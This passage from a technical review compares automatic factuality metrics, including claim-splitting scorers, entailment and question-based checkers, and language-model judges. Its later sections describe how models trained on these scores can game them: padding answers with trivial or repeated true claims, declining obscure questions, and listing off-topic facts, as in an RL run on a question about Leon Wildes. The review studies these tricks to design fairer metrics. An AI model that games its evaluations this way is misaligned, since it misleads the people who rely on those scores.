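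Their context test gives an idea of how common such mismatches are. For 7.9% to 9.8% of claims, depending on the splitting method, the original and expanded claims were each supported by their own evidence, but the evidence for the original did not support the expanded one. Not all of these cases involve the wrong person, since the evidence might lack one of the added details.

Splitting a text into claims can also hide errors about order and cause. "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry and later the one in Physics" contains two true claims, but she won the Physics prize first. If the splitter drops "later", the claims passed to the judge no longer contain the error. For cause, Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating that a karate title "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation as one of the world's best martial artists. Confirming the title and the reputation separately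 does not show that the title strengthened the reputation.

Zheng and colleagues (2025) added event order to the usual list of facts. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) goes further with GAMUT, a benchmark that pairs each question with a description of what a good answer contains. If a process has four required steps, GAMUT has one check for each step and a fifth for their order.

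A contradiction costs more than an omission. If *M* checks pass and the answer contradicts *C* others, with nothing missing or partly right, the score for checks of equal importance is:

(*M* − 2*C*) / (*M* + 2*C*)

An answer that names all four steps but contradicts their order scores (4 − 2) / (4 + 2), or about 0.33. A metric that checked only the steps would give it a perfect score. However, GAMUT cannot check the order of events in an arbitrary text. It works only for its own 1,813 questions, because people and language models had to prepare a description for each one.

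### Whether splitting helps a strong judge

A capable judge might do better with the original text, given the problems splitting can cause. Liu and colleagues tested this on CLEARFACTS, a set of short but difficult claims supplied with evidence. The table gives F1 scores for two sizes of the Qwen3.5 language model, which did both the splitting and the judging.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B | Qwen3.5-122B |
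|---|---|---|
| No splitting | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| TriQua | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| VeriScore | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| RefChecker (subject, relation and object only) | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Checking the whole claim gave the best result with both models, though TriQua came close with the larger one. TriQua did worse mainly because it rejected too many supported claims, since a single rejected part makes the whole claim fail. If the judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported parts, and its errors are independent, a supported claim with four parts passes 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and one with eight parts passes 78% (0.97⁸).

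This rule is much stricter than FActScore's average, in which one wrong verdict lowers the score by only a fraction. The test also leaves out two of the main reasons for splitting. The claims are short, so there is less need to locate errors within them, and the judge does not have to find the evidence.

Splitting may be more useful when the metric has to search for evidence. In an ElementCheck experiment with GPT-4o-mini, rewriting uncertain parts of sentences as claims and searching again raised the share of unsupported sentences detected from 16% to 52%. The share of supported sentences recognized fell from 95% to 89%. Doubling the number of search results for the whole sentence did not help, so the gain in detection probably came from the narrower searches.

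Training can also produce a better splitter. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) first trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 to imitate claims written by the 405-billion-parameter version. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for correct formatting, for claims that led a fixed judge model to the right verdict, and for claims that met a quality checklist.

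The table shows the average results on six test sets with the same judge. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported texts.

| Splitter | Macro-F1 | Claims per text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, FActScore's prompt | 65.5 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, VeriScore's prompt | 69.8 | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers' prompt, untrained | 69.2 | 7.8 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, the researchers' prompt | 71.1 | 8.7 |
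| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 71.8 | 8.1 |

Training made the small model split text into claims about as well as the model 50 times its size. But on two sets of long answers, FELM and BingChat, it scored slightly lower than the untrained small model with the same prompt. The trained model's balanced accuracy on BingChat was 55.5%, not far above guessing.

The judge's accuracy is a poor training signal on its own. When the researchers rewarded only formatting and the judge's accuracy, without the imitation stage or the checklist, the model learned to split text less. Macro-F1 rose from 67.5 to 72.7 on biographical text like the model's training data, but fell from 68.6 to 64.9 on FELM.

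Magomere and colleagues did not test a version without splitting, so their results show that some ways of splitting are better than others, but not that any of them is better than checking the text as a whole. Earlier tests by Peisakhovsky and colleagues were also unfavourable to splitting, because large models found more errors in summaries when they reasoned freely than when they checked atomic facts.

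### Splitting and checking in one pass

Scoring a text claim by claim is also slow and can be expensive. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 evaluating 400 GPT-4o answers with commercial models. They then trained smaller open models to do the same work, but extracting the claims from 400 answers still took about four hours on one graphics card.

*VeriFastScore* (2025) combines the two steps in a single model, which takes the whole answer and the search results and lists the verifiable claims, each with a verdict. The model was trained on claims and verdicts from VeriScore, so it may also have learned to miss details as VeriScore does.

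Wang and colleagues compared VeriFastScore with VeriScore (run with GPT-4o-mini) on their three test sets. VeriFastScore gave a verdict on 88% of the verifiable sentences, compared with 74% for VeriScore, but its balanced accuracy on those sentences was lower (58% against 65%). It used 20 searches per answer instead of 34. However, they also counted more model calls for VeriFastScore (57 against 45), which is surprising for a one-pass method, and they didn't report how much text each metric processed, so the size of the saving is unclear.

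## How the metrics compare on the same human labels

Most developers tested their own metric on texts they had chosen, so a higher score may only mean that the texts were easier. Two studies allow a fairer comparison, though neither includes FActScore. In 2022, *TRUE* ran Q², several entailment models and various other metrics on the same labelled texts. In 2024, Wang, Kulkarni and Qi ran AlignScore and QAFactEval on those texts and others.

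### Eleven datasets and two labels

The 11 datasets in *TRUE* come from earlier research. Five contain news summaries, three contain dialogue replies, two contain short claims with evidence from Wikipedia, and one contains pairs of similar sentences. They range in size from 235 to 63,054 examples.

The original labels took many forms, so the researchers converted them all to "consistent" or "inconsistent", using strict rules. In SummEval, where three experts rated each summary from 1 to 5, a summary counts as consistent only if all three gave it a 5. In BEGIN, a generic reply counts as inconsistent even if it contains no false information, so a metric loses points for accepting it.

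The sentence pairs from the PAWS dataset fit this scheme less well because their labels record whether two sentences mean the same thing. A sentence can leave out half of its source and still be consistent with it. However, in most pairs labeled as different in meaning, the two sentences do contradict each other. In one pair, the first sentence has Tommy Lee producing some music tracks and Michael Beinhorn playing the drums, and the second swaps their roles.

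Earlier studies had mostly reported how well a metric's average scores matched human ratings of whole systems. The benchmark paper argued that such correlations don't help a user who has to accept or reject a single text, so it measured ROC AUC on single texts.

With only two labels, consistent and inconsistent, a long summary with one small error gets the same label as one full of errors. *A Tale of Evaluating Factual Consistency* (2025), a study of long-document summaries, found that fine-grained continuous scores can give a more reliable comparison of evaluation systems than two labels.

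### Questions and entailment find different errors

The table shows the average ROC AUC over nine of the datasets. The average leaves out FEVER and VitaminC, the two sets of claims, because one of the entailment models had been trained on VitaminC, which includes examples from FEVER.

| Metric | ROC AUC (%) |
|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 63.8 |
| QuestEval | 71.4 |
| BARTScore (the probability that a language model assigns to the text) | 72.2 |
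| Q² | 80.7 |
| SummaC, an entailment metric | 81.4 |
| T5 entailment model | 81.5 |
| Average of the two entailment metrics | 83.8 |
| Average of Q² and the T5 entailment model | 84.7 |
| Average of Q² and SummaC | 84.9 |
| Average of all three | 86.0 |

This version of Q² uses T5 models with 11 billion parameters, much larger than the original's, to generate the questions, answer them and compare the answers. The T5 entailment model also has 11 billion parameters and takes the whole source and the whole text as input. SummaC compares each sentence of the text with every sentence of the source, keeps the best match score for each sentence of the text and averages those scores.

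The three best metrics are less than a point apart, but they do well on different texts. Q² was significantly better than every other single metric on PAWS and on two of the three dialogue datasets, including the one its own developers had labelled. The T5 entailment model was significantly better on FEVER, VitaminC and MNBM, a set of one-sentence news summaries.

Combining Q² with either entailment metric also helped more than combining the two entailment metrics with each other. This suggests that generated questions catch some errors that entailment models miss, even though the questions don't reliably show which words are wrong.

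A metric with a ROC AUC of 86.0 still misclassifies many texts. When the threshold was tuned separately for each dataset on the test texts, the combined metric classified 79.2% of texts correctly on average, and Q² alone classified 75.7%. Accuracy would probably be lower on a new kind of text, because a user without labels for it couldn't tune the threshold.

Model size also affects the score. A smaller T5 entailment model scored 76.8, almost five points below the large one. The study did not run Q² with its original models, which would probably have scored lower as well.

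All three metrics did worse when the source was longer than about 200 tokens, but the T5 entailment model and Q² stayed above 82.5% on sources of more than 500 tokens. Length may not be the only cause, because only the news summaries in this analysis had sources longer than 286 tokens, and summaries may be harder to check than dialogue replies or short claims.

Averaging hid some errors. One article said that French police had interviewed the presidential candidate François Fillon and his wife over claims that she was paid for fake work. The summary changed this to claims that she "worked illegally". Most of Q²'s questions had the same answer in both texts, so the summary's average score was high. The researchers found subtle errors like this in 21 of 180 difficult examples. They suggested using the lowest score in a text instead of the average, which would catch more errors but also reject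 more accurate texts.

Personal remarks caused 10 of the 62 dialogue errors the researchers examined, and had also been a problem for the original Q². For example, one system wrote "I've never heard of stamps" before correctly explaining the word "philately".

### AlignScore on the same texts

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi compared AlignScore with older metrics and with LIM-RA, their retrained version of it, on four benchmarks:

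- SummaC has five sets of news summaries here. The researchers left out its sixth because some of its negative labels do not concern factual errors. The SummaC metric has the same name as the benchmark.
- TRUE has the 11 datasets described above.
- SummEdits has summaries from ten domains, including podcasts, sales calls and Shakespeare. GPT-3.5-Turbo introduced errors into summaries that were otherwise consistent.
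- LLMR has seven datasets of text by language models, including biographies and statements about scientific papers.

The table gives the average ROC AUC in percent.

| Metric | SummaC | TRUE | TRUE without PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC | SummEdits | LLMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | 72.4 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 57.6 | – |
| QAFactEval | 82.9 | 80.1 | 79.4 | 69.4 | – |
| SummaC metric | 80.5 | 82.5 | 78.7 | 59.6 | – |
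| AlignScore | 82.9 | 86.2 | 82.0 | 80.6 | 68.5 |
| LIM-RA | 87.6 | 87.0 | 83.3 | 84.6 | 73.2 |

AlignScore ran without its usual clean-up rules here, so its figures are below those first published.

AlignScore and QAFactEval tied on SummaC, but their scores differed widely on one dataset. QAFactEval was ahead on four of the five, though on one of them by only 0.1 points. AlignScore matched it overall because it scored 78.1 on XSumFaith, a set of one-sentence summaries, where QAFactEval scored 65.1. A one-sentence summary contains few phrases to ask about, which may put a question-based metric at a disadvantage.

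On the TRUE benchmark, AlignScore scored between 94.9 and 98.4 on PAWS, FEVER and VitaminC, which closely resemble its training data. Excluding these three datasets reduces its lead over QAFactEval from 6.1 points to 2.6.

AlignScore's lead was largest on SummEdits, at 11.2 points. QAFactEval led in only one of the ten domains, news. Its developers had used news text to choose its components, so its settings may not carry over to other subjects. AlignScore also scored poorly outside its usual range, at 61.6 on summaries of legislative bills.

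Two features of LLMR probably contributed to AlignScore's drop to 68.5. Four of LLMR's seven datasets use scientific papers as sources, some up to 16,000 tokens long. In another, where AlignScore scored 62.7, the claim is the answer to a question, but the metric doesn't receive the question. If the whole claim is "1958", the metric can only check whether that year fits somewhere in the source. Language-model text alone probably doesn't explain the drop, because a language model also wrote the errors in SummEdits, where AlignScore scored 80.6.

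The 2024 study did not run Q², but combining its figures with those from the 2022 study is reasonable. Both studies used the same versions of the TRUE datasets, and their QuestEval results differ by at most 1.1 points on any dataset. The table covers the eight datasets that are not close to AlignScore's training data.

| Dataset | Q² (T5) | T5 entailment model | QAFactEval | AlignScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
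| FRANK (news summaries) | 87.8 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 88.7 |
| SummEval (news summaries) | 78.8 | 80.5 | 80.9 | 71.4 |
| QAGS (CNN/DailyMail summaries) | 83.5 | 82.1 | 83.9 | 89.6 |
| QAGS (XSum summaries) | 70.9 | 83.8 | 76.1 | 83.1 |
| MNBM (XSum summaries) | 68.7 | 77.9 | 67.3 | 78.2 |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 79.7 | 82.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Q² test set (dialogue) | 80.9 | 72.7 | 75.8 | 79.1 |
| DialFact (dialogue) | 86.1 | 77.7 | 81.8 | 85.0 |
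| Average | 79.6 | 80.8 | 79.4 | 82.0 |

AlignScore averages 2.4 points higher than Q² and uses a far smaller model. The larger version of AlignScore has 355 million parameters, according to *Discourse-Driven Evaluation* (2025). Nearly all of AlignScore's lead comes from summaries, especially one-sentence ones. Q² was designed for dialogue and scores slightly higher on two of the three dialogue datasets.

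The combination of Q² with the two entailment metrics averages 85.3 on the same eight datasets, higher than AlignScore or LIM-RA. The three combined metrics are from 2022 and together need much more computation than either of those single, better-trained classifiers. AlignScore's usual clean-up might narrow the gap in scores.

### Language models as judges

Wang, Kulkarni and Qi also asked GPT-3.5-Turbo whether each claim was consistent with its source. Language models don't automatically produce the graded score that ROC AUC requires, so the researchers reported balanced accuracy instead. On SummaC, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 73.5% without worked examples and 76.7% with ten, while AlignScore scored 74.0% and LIM-RA 78.5%. On SummEdits, GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 71.6% without examples and 69.8% with ten, while AlignScore scored 71.9% and LIM-RA 76.7%. In 2024, a small trained classifier could therefore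 match or beat a popular language model on these benchmarks.

Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) took the same approach further in *MiniCheck*. They had GPT-4 write realistic errors and used them to train small models to check every fact in a claim, including facts that require combining several sentences. They tested these models on LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark they built from 11 recent datasets covering summaries, search-based answers and claims from Wikipedia. A MiniCheck model with 770 million parameters matched GPT-4's accuracy at 1/400 of the cost.

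*HalluGuard* (2025) lists results for a larger MiniCheck model and several language models. The table shows balanced accuracy for all 11 datasets together and for three of them separately. WiCE contains claims from Wikipedia, and ExpertQA contains answers to specialists' questions.

| Judge | Average | WiCE | AggreFact-CNN (news summaries) | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 83.0 | 65.5 | 59.2 |
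| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.2 | 77.7 | 67.6 | 60.9 |
| GPT-4o | 75.9 | 78.5 | 68.1 | 59.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 74.0 | 76.3 | 61.8 | 58.3 |

Progress on this benchmark has been slow. *GauntletScore* (November 2026) reported an average of 79.5% for a new checker, only about two points above MiniCheck-7B. The checker reached 76.5% on AggreFact-CNN, a large improvement, but only 60.0% on ExpertQA. Checkers of very different ages and designs all reach only about 60% on ExpertQA, so its labels may be part of the problem.

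Newer comparisons of Q² with language models are harder to interpret. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Q² and GPT-4 on three parts of BEGIN and two parts of HaluEval, a collection of ChatGPT's answers and dialogue replies. GPT-4 had an average F1 score of 0.74, and Q² had an average area under the precision–recall curve of 0.68. These are different measures, so the scores can't be used to rank them.

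The paper gives 0.50 as the chance level for the second measure, which is correct only if half of the examples are positive. It also describes two parts of BEGIN as skewed, so some of Q²'s figures may be less impressive than they look.

Q² also varied widely between datasets, from 0.54 on HaluEval's dialogues to 0.82 on its answers. A combination of five metrics, including Q² and GPT-4, varied even more, from 0.42 to 0.96, so combining metrics is not always as reliable as it seemed in the 2022 results.

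*Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* compares QuestEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4o-mini on texts of different difficulty. The researchers trained a small classifier to predict the human labels from surface features such as word overlap. A text counted as easy if the classifier was right and confident, and as hard if it was wrong and at least fairly confident. All four metrics did worse on the hard texts. QuestEval's performance dropped sharply, while that of the others fell less on texts of medium difficulty.

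QuestEval's scores also did not rise meaningfully after people corrected the errors in a summary. GPT-4o-mini did best in this test. Its scores were higher for the corrected summaries and changed little after harmless rewording.

Like GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini sometimes relies on its training instead of the source. The researchers gave it Wikipedia articles altered to include a false statement, each with two summaries, one repeating the false statement and one giving the true fact. Only the false summary agreed with the article, but GPT-4o-mini preferred the true one in 3.1% of cases. With unaltered articles, it preferred the unsupported summary in only 0.2% of cases. The effect is small, but it would matter for fiction, disputed claims and facts that have changed since the model was trained.

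### When the labels are wrong

*TRUE* examined 80 texts that Q² and both entailment metrics had all misclassified, and judged the human label wrong in 35 of them. It also judged the label wrong in 27 of 100 texts that only one or two of the metrics had misclassified, and in 10 of 100 texts chosen at random.

Even an error rate of 10% limits the scores that a metric can reach. Suppose half of the texts in a dataset are consistent, and people have mislabelled 10% of each half at random. ROC AUC compares a text labelled consistent with one labelled inconsistent. For a perfect metric, there are three cases:

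- Both labels are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, and the metric ranks them correctly.
- Both labels are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of pairs, and the metric appears to rank them the wrong way round.
- One label is wrong in the other 18%. Both texts are then of the same kind, so the order is a coin toss.

A perfect metric would score 81% + 9% = 90%, so the combined metric's average of 86.0 may be closer to the maximum than it seems. But the share of wrong labels probably differs between datasets, since the same combination reached 94.7% on FEVER.

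Wrong labels may also explain part of the drop on hard texts in the test with GPT-4o-mini. If an annotator mislabels an obviously consistent text, a classifier based on surface features will predict a different label with high confidence, so the text will count as hard.

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, checked labels more systematically. They took 1,749 claims from the 11 datasets of LLM-AggreFact and three others, and had four language models judge each one. If any model disagreed with the human label, three further checks tested whether that model's reasoning was complete, coherent and sound. Two researchers then examined each of the 344 remaining claims by hand.

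The researchers found that 117 of these claims had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous. The language models had been wrong in only 68 cases. The researchers corrected the wrong labels and moved the ambiguous claims to a separate set, GrayFacts. The remaining 1,590 claims form a test set called ClearFacts.

In one ambiguous case, a news article called a football club "United" and the claim called it the "Red Devils". A reader who knows this is Manchester United's nickname would accept the claim, but others might reject it. Even the researchers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims they examined.

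The new labels changed the ranking of the judges. The table gives macro-F1 in percent.

| Judge | Before correction | ClearFacts | GrayFacts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 86.0 | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 81.2 | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 85.4 | 9.4 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 82.9 | 8.7 |
| R1-Llama 3.3 70B | 69.7 | 81.7 | 11.1 |

MiniCheck fell from second place to fifth. Adding nine worked examples to the prompt raised o1's score further, to 88.7, the best result in the study. MiniCheck was weakest on claims that require multi-step reasoning or reading tables. It scored 59.3 on CoverBench, which contains such claims, while o1 with examples scored 75.1. The gap was only 3.4 points on the claims from LLM-AggreFact.

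The correction process probably favours language models somewhat. Seo and colleagues looked for errors only where a language model disagreed with the label, so ClearFacts still contains mistakes that the models shared with the annotators. They left the four models that flagged the claims out of the ranking, but other language models are likely to make similar judgements.

The effect is visible in the GrayFacts column, where o1 scored 9.4, although random guessing would score roughly 50 on a balanced set. Seo and colleagues suggest that the original datasets followed different conventions for ambiguous cases. A simpler explanation is that a claim could enter GrayFacts only if a language model had disagreed with its label. MiniCheck, which was trained specifically to check claims, agreed with the language models less often.

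The results for individual datasets support the suspicion about ExpertQA. Among the 11 datasets from LLM-AggreFact, correcting the labels reduced the number of claims labeled "unsupported" most in AggreFact-CNN, from 47 to 21, and in ExpertQA, from 50 to 29. Every judge in the earlier table also scored lowest on these two datasets. This overlap is partly expected, because the search for errors started from cases where language models disagreed with the labels. But people confirmed the corrections, so the low scores on these datasets partly reflect bad labels.

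Seo and colleagues found that about 16% of the claims had wrong or ambiguous labels, but warned against applying that figure to the original datasets because they had already filtered out many vague claims and balanced the sample. In 2026, Liu and colleagues examined 50 mistakes that their claim-splitting metric, TriQua, had made on ClearFacts and found that flawed or ambiguous labels were still among the main causes.

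### Why FActScore is missing

None of these comparisons tests FActScore, AlignScore and Q² on the same texts. FActScore retrieves its own evidence, and most of its judge's errors began in that step. AlignScore and Q² are given the source, so they can't make retrieval errors.

The measures differ as well. FActScore's "less than 2% error" applies to a system's average score, whereas a ROC AUC of 82.0 applies to single texts. Papers on later claim-splitting metrics report the correlation between metric and human scores for individual biographies, which was mostly between 0.88 and 0.91 in the tests by Liu and colleagues. No formula converts one of these numbers into another. Even for a single metric on the same benchmark, the result can depend heavily on the measure. On SummaC, AlignScore has a ROC AUC of 82.9% but a balanced accuracy of 74.0%.

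*Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) tested AlignScore in a setting close to FActScore's, using it to compare single claims from long answers with retrieved documents. It measured calibration, which is how well the scores work as probabilities. If a metric is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims it scores at 0.7 are supported. AlignScore's average deviation from this ideal was small, at 0.05. Good calibration makes scores easier to interpret, but it does not guarantee that the metric separates supported claims from unsupported ones well. For example, a metric that gave every claim the same score, equal to the overall share of supported claims, would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell the two kinds of claim apart.

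Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris (2025), in *Faithfulness metric fusion*, trained a model to weight word overlap, text similarity, graph comparisons and a language model's judgements so that the combined score would match human ratings. They did not include FActScore, AlignScore or Q², so their results do not show how these three compare. For long answers, the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.659 for the best single metric to 0.795 for the combination. For short answers and for summaries of conversations, it rose by 0.005 or less. Each setting had only about 100 rated examples, and the combination was tested on only a held-out part of them, so even the large gain is uncertain.

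The same study offers some support for FActScore's basic idea. When a language model rated a whole summary on a five-point scale, its ratings had a correlation of 0.164 with human ratings. When it rated each point in the summary separately and Malin and colleagues averaged the ratings, the correlation was 0.465. However, the human raters had also scored the summaries point by point, which gave the second method an advantage.

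## What happens when models are trained or tuned to score well

Most of the tests so far scored models that weren't trained to do well on these metrics. Developers now also use the scores as training targets, and a model can raise its score without getting better at the facts. FActScore and its successors are especially vulnerable to this because they reward precision.

### Four cheap ways to raise precision

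The invented biography of Charles Babbage used earlier contains eight claims when split finely, and Wikipedia supports six. Here is how small changes affect its score.

| Version of the biography | Supported claims | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 6 of 8 | 75% |
| Only "He was born in London in 1791" | 2 of 2 | 100% |
| Original, with that sentence repeated four more times | 14 of 16 | 88% |
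| Original, plus "He was a person", "He had parents", "He lived on Earth" and "He was alive in 1800" | 10 of 12 | 83% |

The last two versions still contain both errors.

The fourth way to raise the score is to decline to answer, because FActScore leaves refusals out of the average. Suppose a model scores 80% on famous people and 16% on obscure ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, it would score 48%, but it would score 80% if it refused to write about the obscure people.

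Equal scores can hide large differences between models, even without deliberate gaming. Min and colleagues estimated a FActScore of about 40% for both Alpaca 7B and Vicuna 7B, two open models from 2023. But Vicuna wrote 46 facts per biography and Alpaca only 17, so Vicuna gave more than twice as many supported facts, even after allowing for the 9% of prompts it declined. Min and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the refusal rate and the average number of facts alongside the score.

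### Core: removing repeated and trivial claims

In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed how far padding can raise a score. They trained Mistral-7B and the much weaker GPT-2 to write biographies full of either trivial or repeated statements. They also built a filter, Core, that removes such claims after the splitting step and before the judge checks them.

Core keeps the most informative set of claims in which no claim implies another. It weights each claim by how informative it is, calculated as −ln *p*, where *p* is the claim's estimated probability given only a generic statement such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous". A claim with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.11, and one with a probability of 0.01 gets 4.6. Core drops claims that the generic statements already imply. In the Babbage example, it should keep one copy of the repeated sentence's claims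 and remove the four trivial ones, which would return the score to 75%.

The table shows FActScores in percent for the generated biographies.

| Text | Without Core | With Core |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0 | 49.6 |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0 | 36.2 |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0 | 21.9 |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2 | 0.7 |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4 | 5.4 |

Without Core, GPT-2's trivial biographies scored 28 points higher than Mistral's ordinary ones. GPT-2's repetitive biographies scored badly, probably because a model has to produce at least one true fact before repeating it can raise its score.

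In another test, Jiang and colleagues falsified about half of the supported claims in ordinary biographies and then added filler. With enough filler, the altered biographies got higher FActScores than the originals, but this never happened when Core was used.

Core also lowers the scores of ordinary texts. On medical questions, where the researchers used SAFE instead of FActScore, the score for Mistral's ordinary answers fell from 83.4% to 71.3%. The lower figure may be more accurate, but the researchers did not compare either one with human labels. They tested only whether Core stops padding from raising scores.

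### F1@K and the choice of K

SAFE's combination of precision and recall, usually called F1@K, penalizes an answer for being too short, which Core does not. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses F1@K to evaluate a program that corrects false claims in an answer and removes unverified ones. Precision alone would reward that program for deleting too much.

Recall here is min(1, *S* / *K*), where *S* is the number of supported claims and *K* is the number that counts as a full answer. The hard part is choosing *K*. Suppose answer A has 10 claims, all supported, and answer B has 40 claims, 30 of them supported.

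| | Precision | Recall at K = 10 | F1@10 | Recall at K = 30 | F1@30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A wins at *K* = 10 and B wins at *K* = 30. The order changes when *K* passes about 13.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues set *K* to the median number of claims per answer, which is a common choice. But the median depends on which models are in the comparison, so adding a few wordy models can change the scores of all the others.

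F1@K also does not prevent padding from raising the score. With *K* set to 14, the original Babbage biography scores 0.55 and the version with the repeated sentence scores 0.93, because the repeated claims raise both precision and recall.

### GAMUT: checking for the facts a good answer needs

GAMUT, the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, starts from a list of what a good answer should contain instead of counting supported claims. It also checks the order of events. It uses questions people might ask while wearing smart glasses, such as what dish they are looking at and how to make it.

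Each check has one of three levels of importance, weighted 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so an answer that covers all the critical content and nothing else scores 0.6. If many answers are acceptable, a check can require "at least 2 of the following" instead of particular ones. Repeating content or adding true statements that no check covers does not raise the score.

The best of the 14 models tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 58.7%. It also proposed the questions and helped write the lists, which may have given it an advantage, although people reviewed both. GAMUT can't replace a precision metric, because a false statement doesn't lower the score unless it contradicts one of the checks.

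### From measuring to training

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, were among the first to train models on FActScore. Their method, FactTune, has a model write ten biographies of each person and scores them all. For every pair with different scores, it trains the model to make the higher-scoring biography more likely and the other less likely. This training uses direct preference optimization (DPO) and needs no human labels.

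For Llama-2 7B, the number of correct facts per biography rose from 12.2 to 17.1 and the number of incorrect ones fell from 5.2 to 2.0, so the model had not simply learned to say less. People also checked biographies by the older Llama-1 7B against Wikipedia. By their count, accuracy rose from 58% to 85%, about as much as the FActScore, which rose from 67% to 92%. On medical questions, accuracy by human count rose from 66% to 84%.

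The training changed the style of the biographies, which had simpler sentences and were not always in chronological order. The biographies covered only well-known people, about whom even a small model has learned a fair amount.

In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) trained models on biographies that a model had written with the help of retrieved passages. These biographies had a FActScore of 55.4, compared with 39.1 for the model's unaided biographies. But a model trained to imitate them scored 35.7, and one trained with DPO to prefer them to its own text scored 23.5. The likely reason is that this training teaches a model to state facts it hasn't learned.

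FLAME therefore trains a model on its own answers to factual questions and on human answers to other requests. It then uses two kinds of preference pairs, one for factual precision and one for following instructions. The table compares three versions of Llama-2 70B. The win rate is how often GPT-4 preferred a model's answers to the standard version's on a general set of requests.

| Preference training | FActScore | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Win rate |
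|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions only (standard) | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 | 50.0% |
| Factual precision only | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 | 40.8% |
| FLAME | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 51.2% |

Training on precision alone gave nearly the same FActScore as FLAME but fewer correct facts and less helpful answers. FActScore normally penalizes answers with fewer than ten facts, but the researchers left out this penalty because they expected the win rate to show whether answers lacked detail.

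### A reward for precision, detail and relevance

FactTune and FLAME score a fixed set of answers before preference training begins. In online reinforcement learning, the model writes new answers throughout training and gets a reward for each, so it has more chances to find loopholes. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) describes one from early experiments. Asked who Leon Wildes is, the model replied that he is an immigration attorney and that it had few details about his work, then listed many correct facts about immigration law.

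To prevent this, they used a reward with three terms:

reward = *S* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* ln(1 + *S*) + *μB*

The first term is precision (*S* supported claims out of *T*) with a "+ 1" that also discourages very short answers, because a single correct claim scores 0.5 and 50 correct claims score 0.98. The second term rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. *B* is 1 if a judge model rates the answer above the untrained model's, and 0 otherwise. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

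The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B with several versions of this reward, using a faster version of VeriScore to count the claims. The table gives averages over six benchmarks. GPT-4o judged the win rate against the untrained model.

| Reward | *λ* | *μ* | Precision | Supported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
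| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The version with the highest precision had the lowest win rate. The researchers found that it had added general statements with little bearing on the question. Neither precision nor F1@K would have detected this problem, because the version also produced far more supported claims than the untrained model.

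The main version uses precision and relevance and leaves out the detail term. It raised precision by 23.1 points and the number of supported claims by 23%.

But the relevance term is so small that an off-topic answer can earn a higher reward than a relevant one. Suppose a relevant answer has 20 supported claims out of 25 and the judge prefers it. Its reward is 20/26 + 0.1, or about 0.87. An off-topic answer with 40 supported claims out of 41 gets 40/42, or about 0.95, even though the judge rejects it.

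Other researchers use stricter rewards. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a long answer 1 point for accuracy if the reference material supports every claim, and 0 otherwise. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) compares its method with this kind of all-or-nothing reward and with one based on VeriScore.

Rewarding an answer only if every claim is right discourages padding but also favours short answers. If each claim independently has a 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims earns the reward 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36%. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead uses a checklist of facts prepared in advance for each question, plus a general quality score and a penalty for excessive length.

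### Five methods, reproduced

In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five methods for training models to be more factual. They included FLAME and the three-term reward, which they call FactGRPO. The others were:

- *FactAlign*, which labels answers as desirable if their F1@100 is above the model's average, and also uses labels for single sentences;
- KnowRL, which rewards short answers with +2 if they are right, −1 if they are wrong and +1 if the model declines;
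- FAITH, which estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds this estimate to the prompt and rewards the model for acting accordingly.

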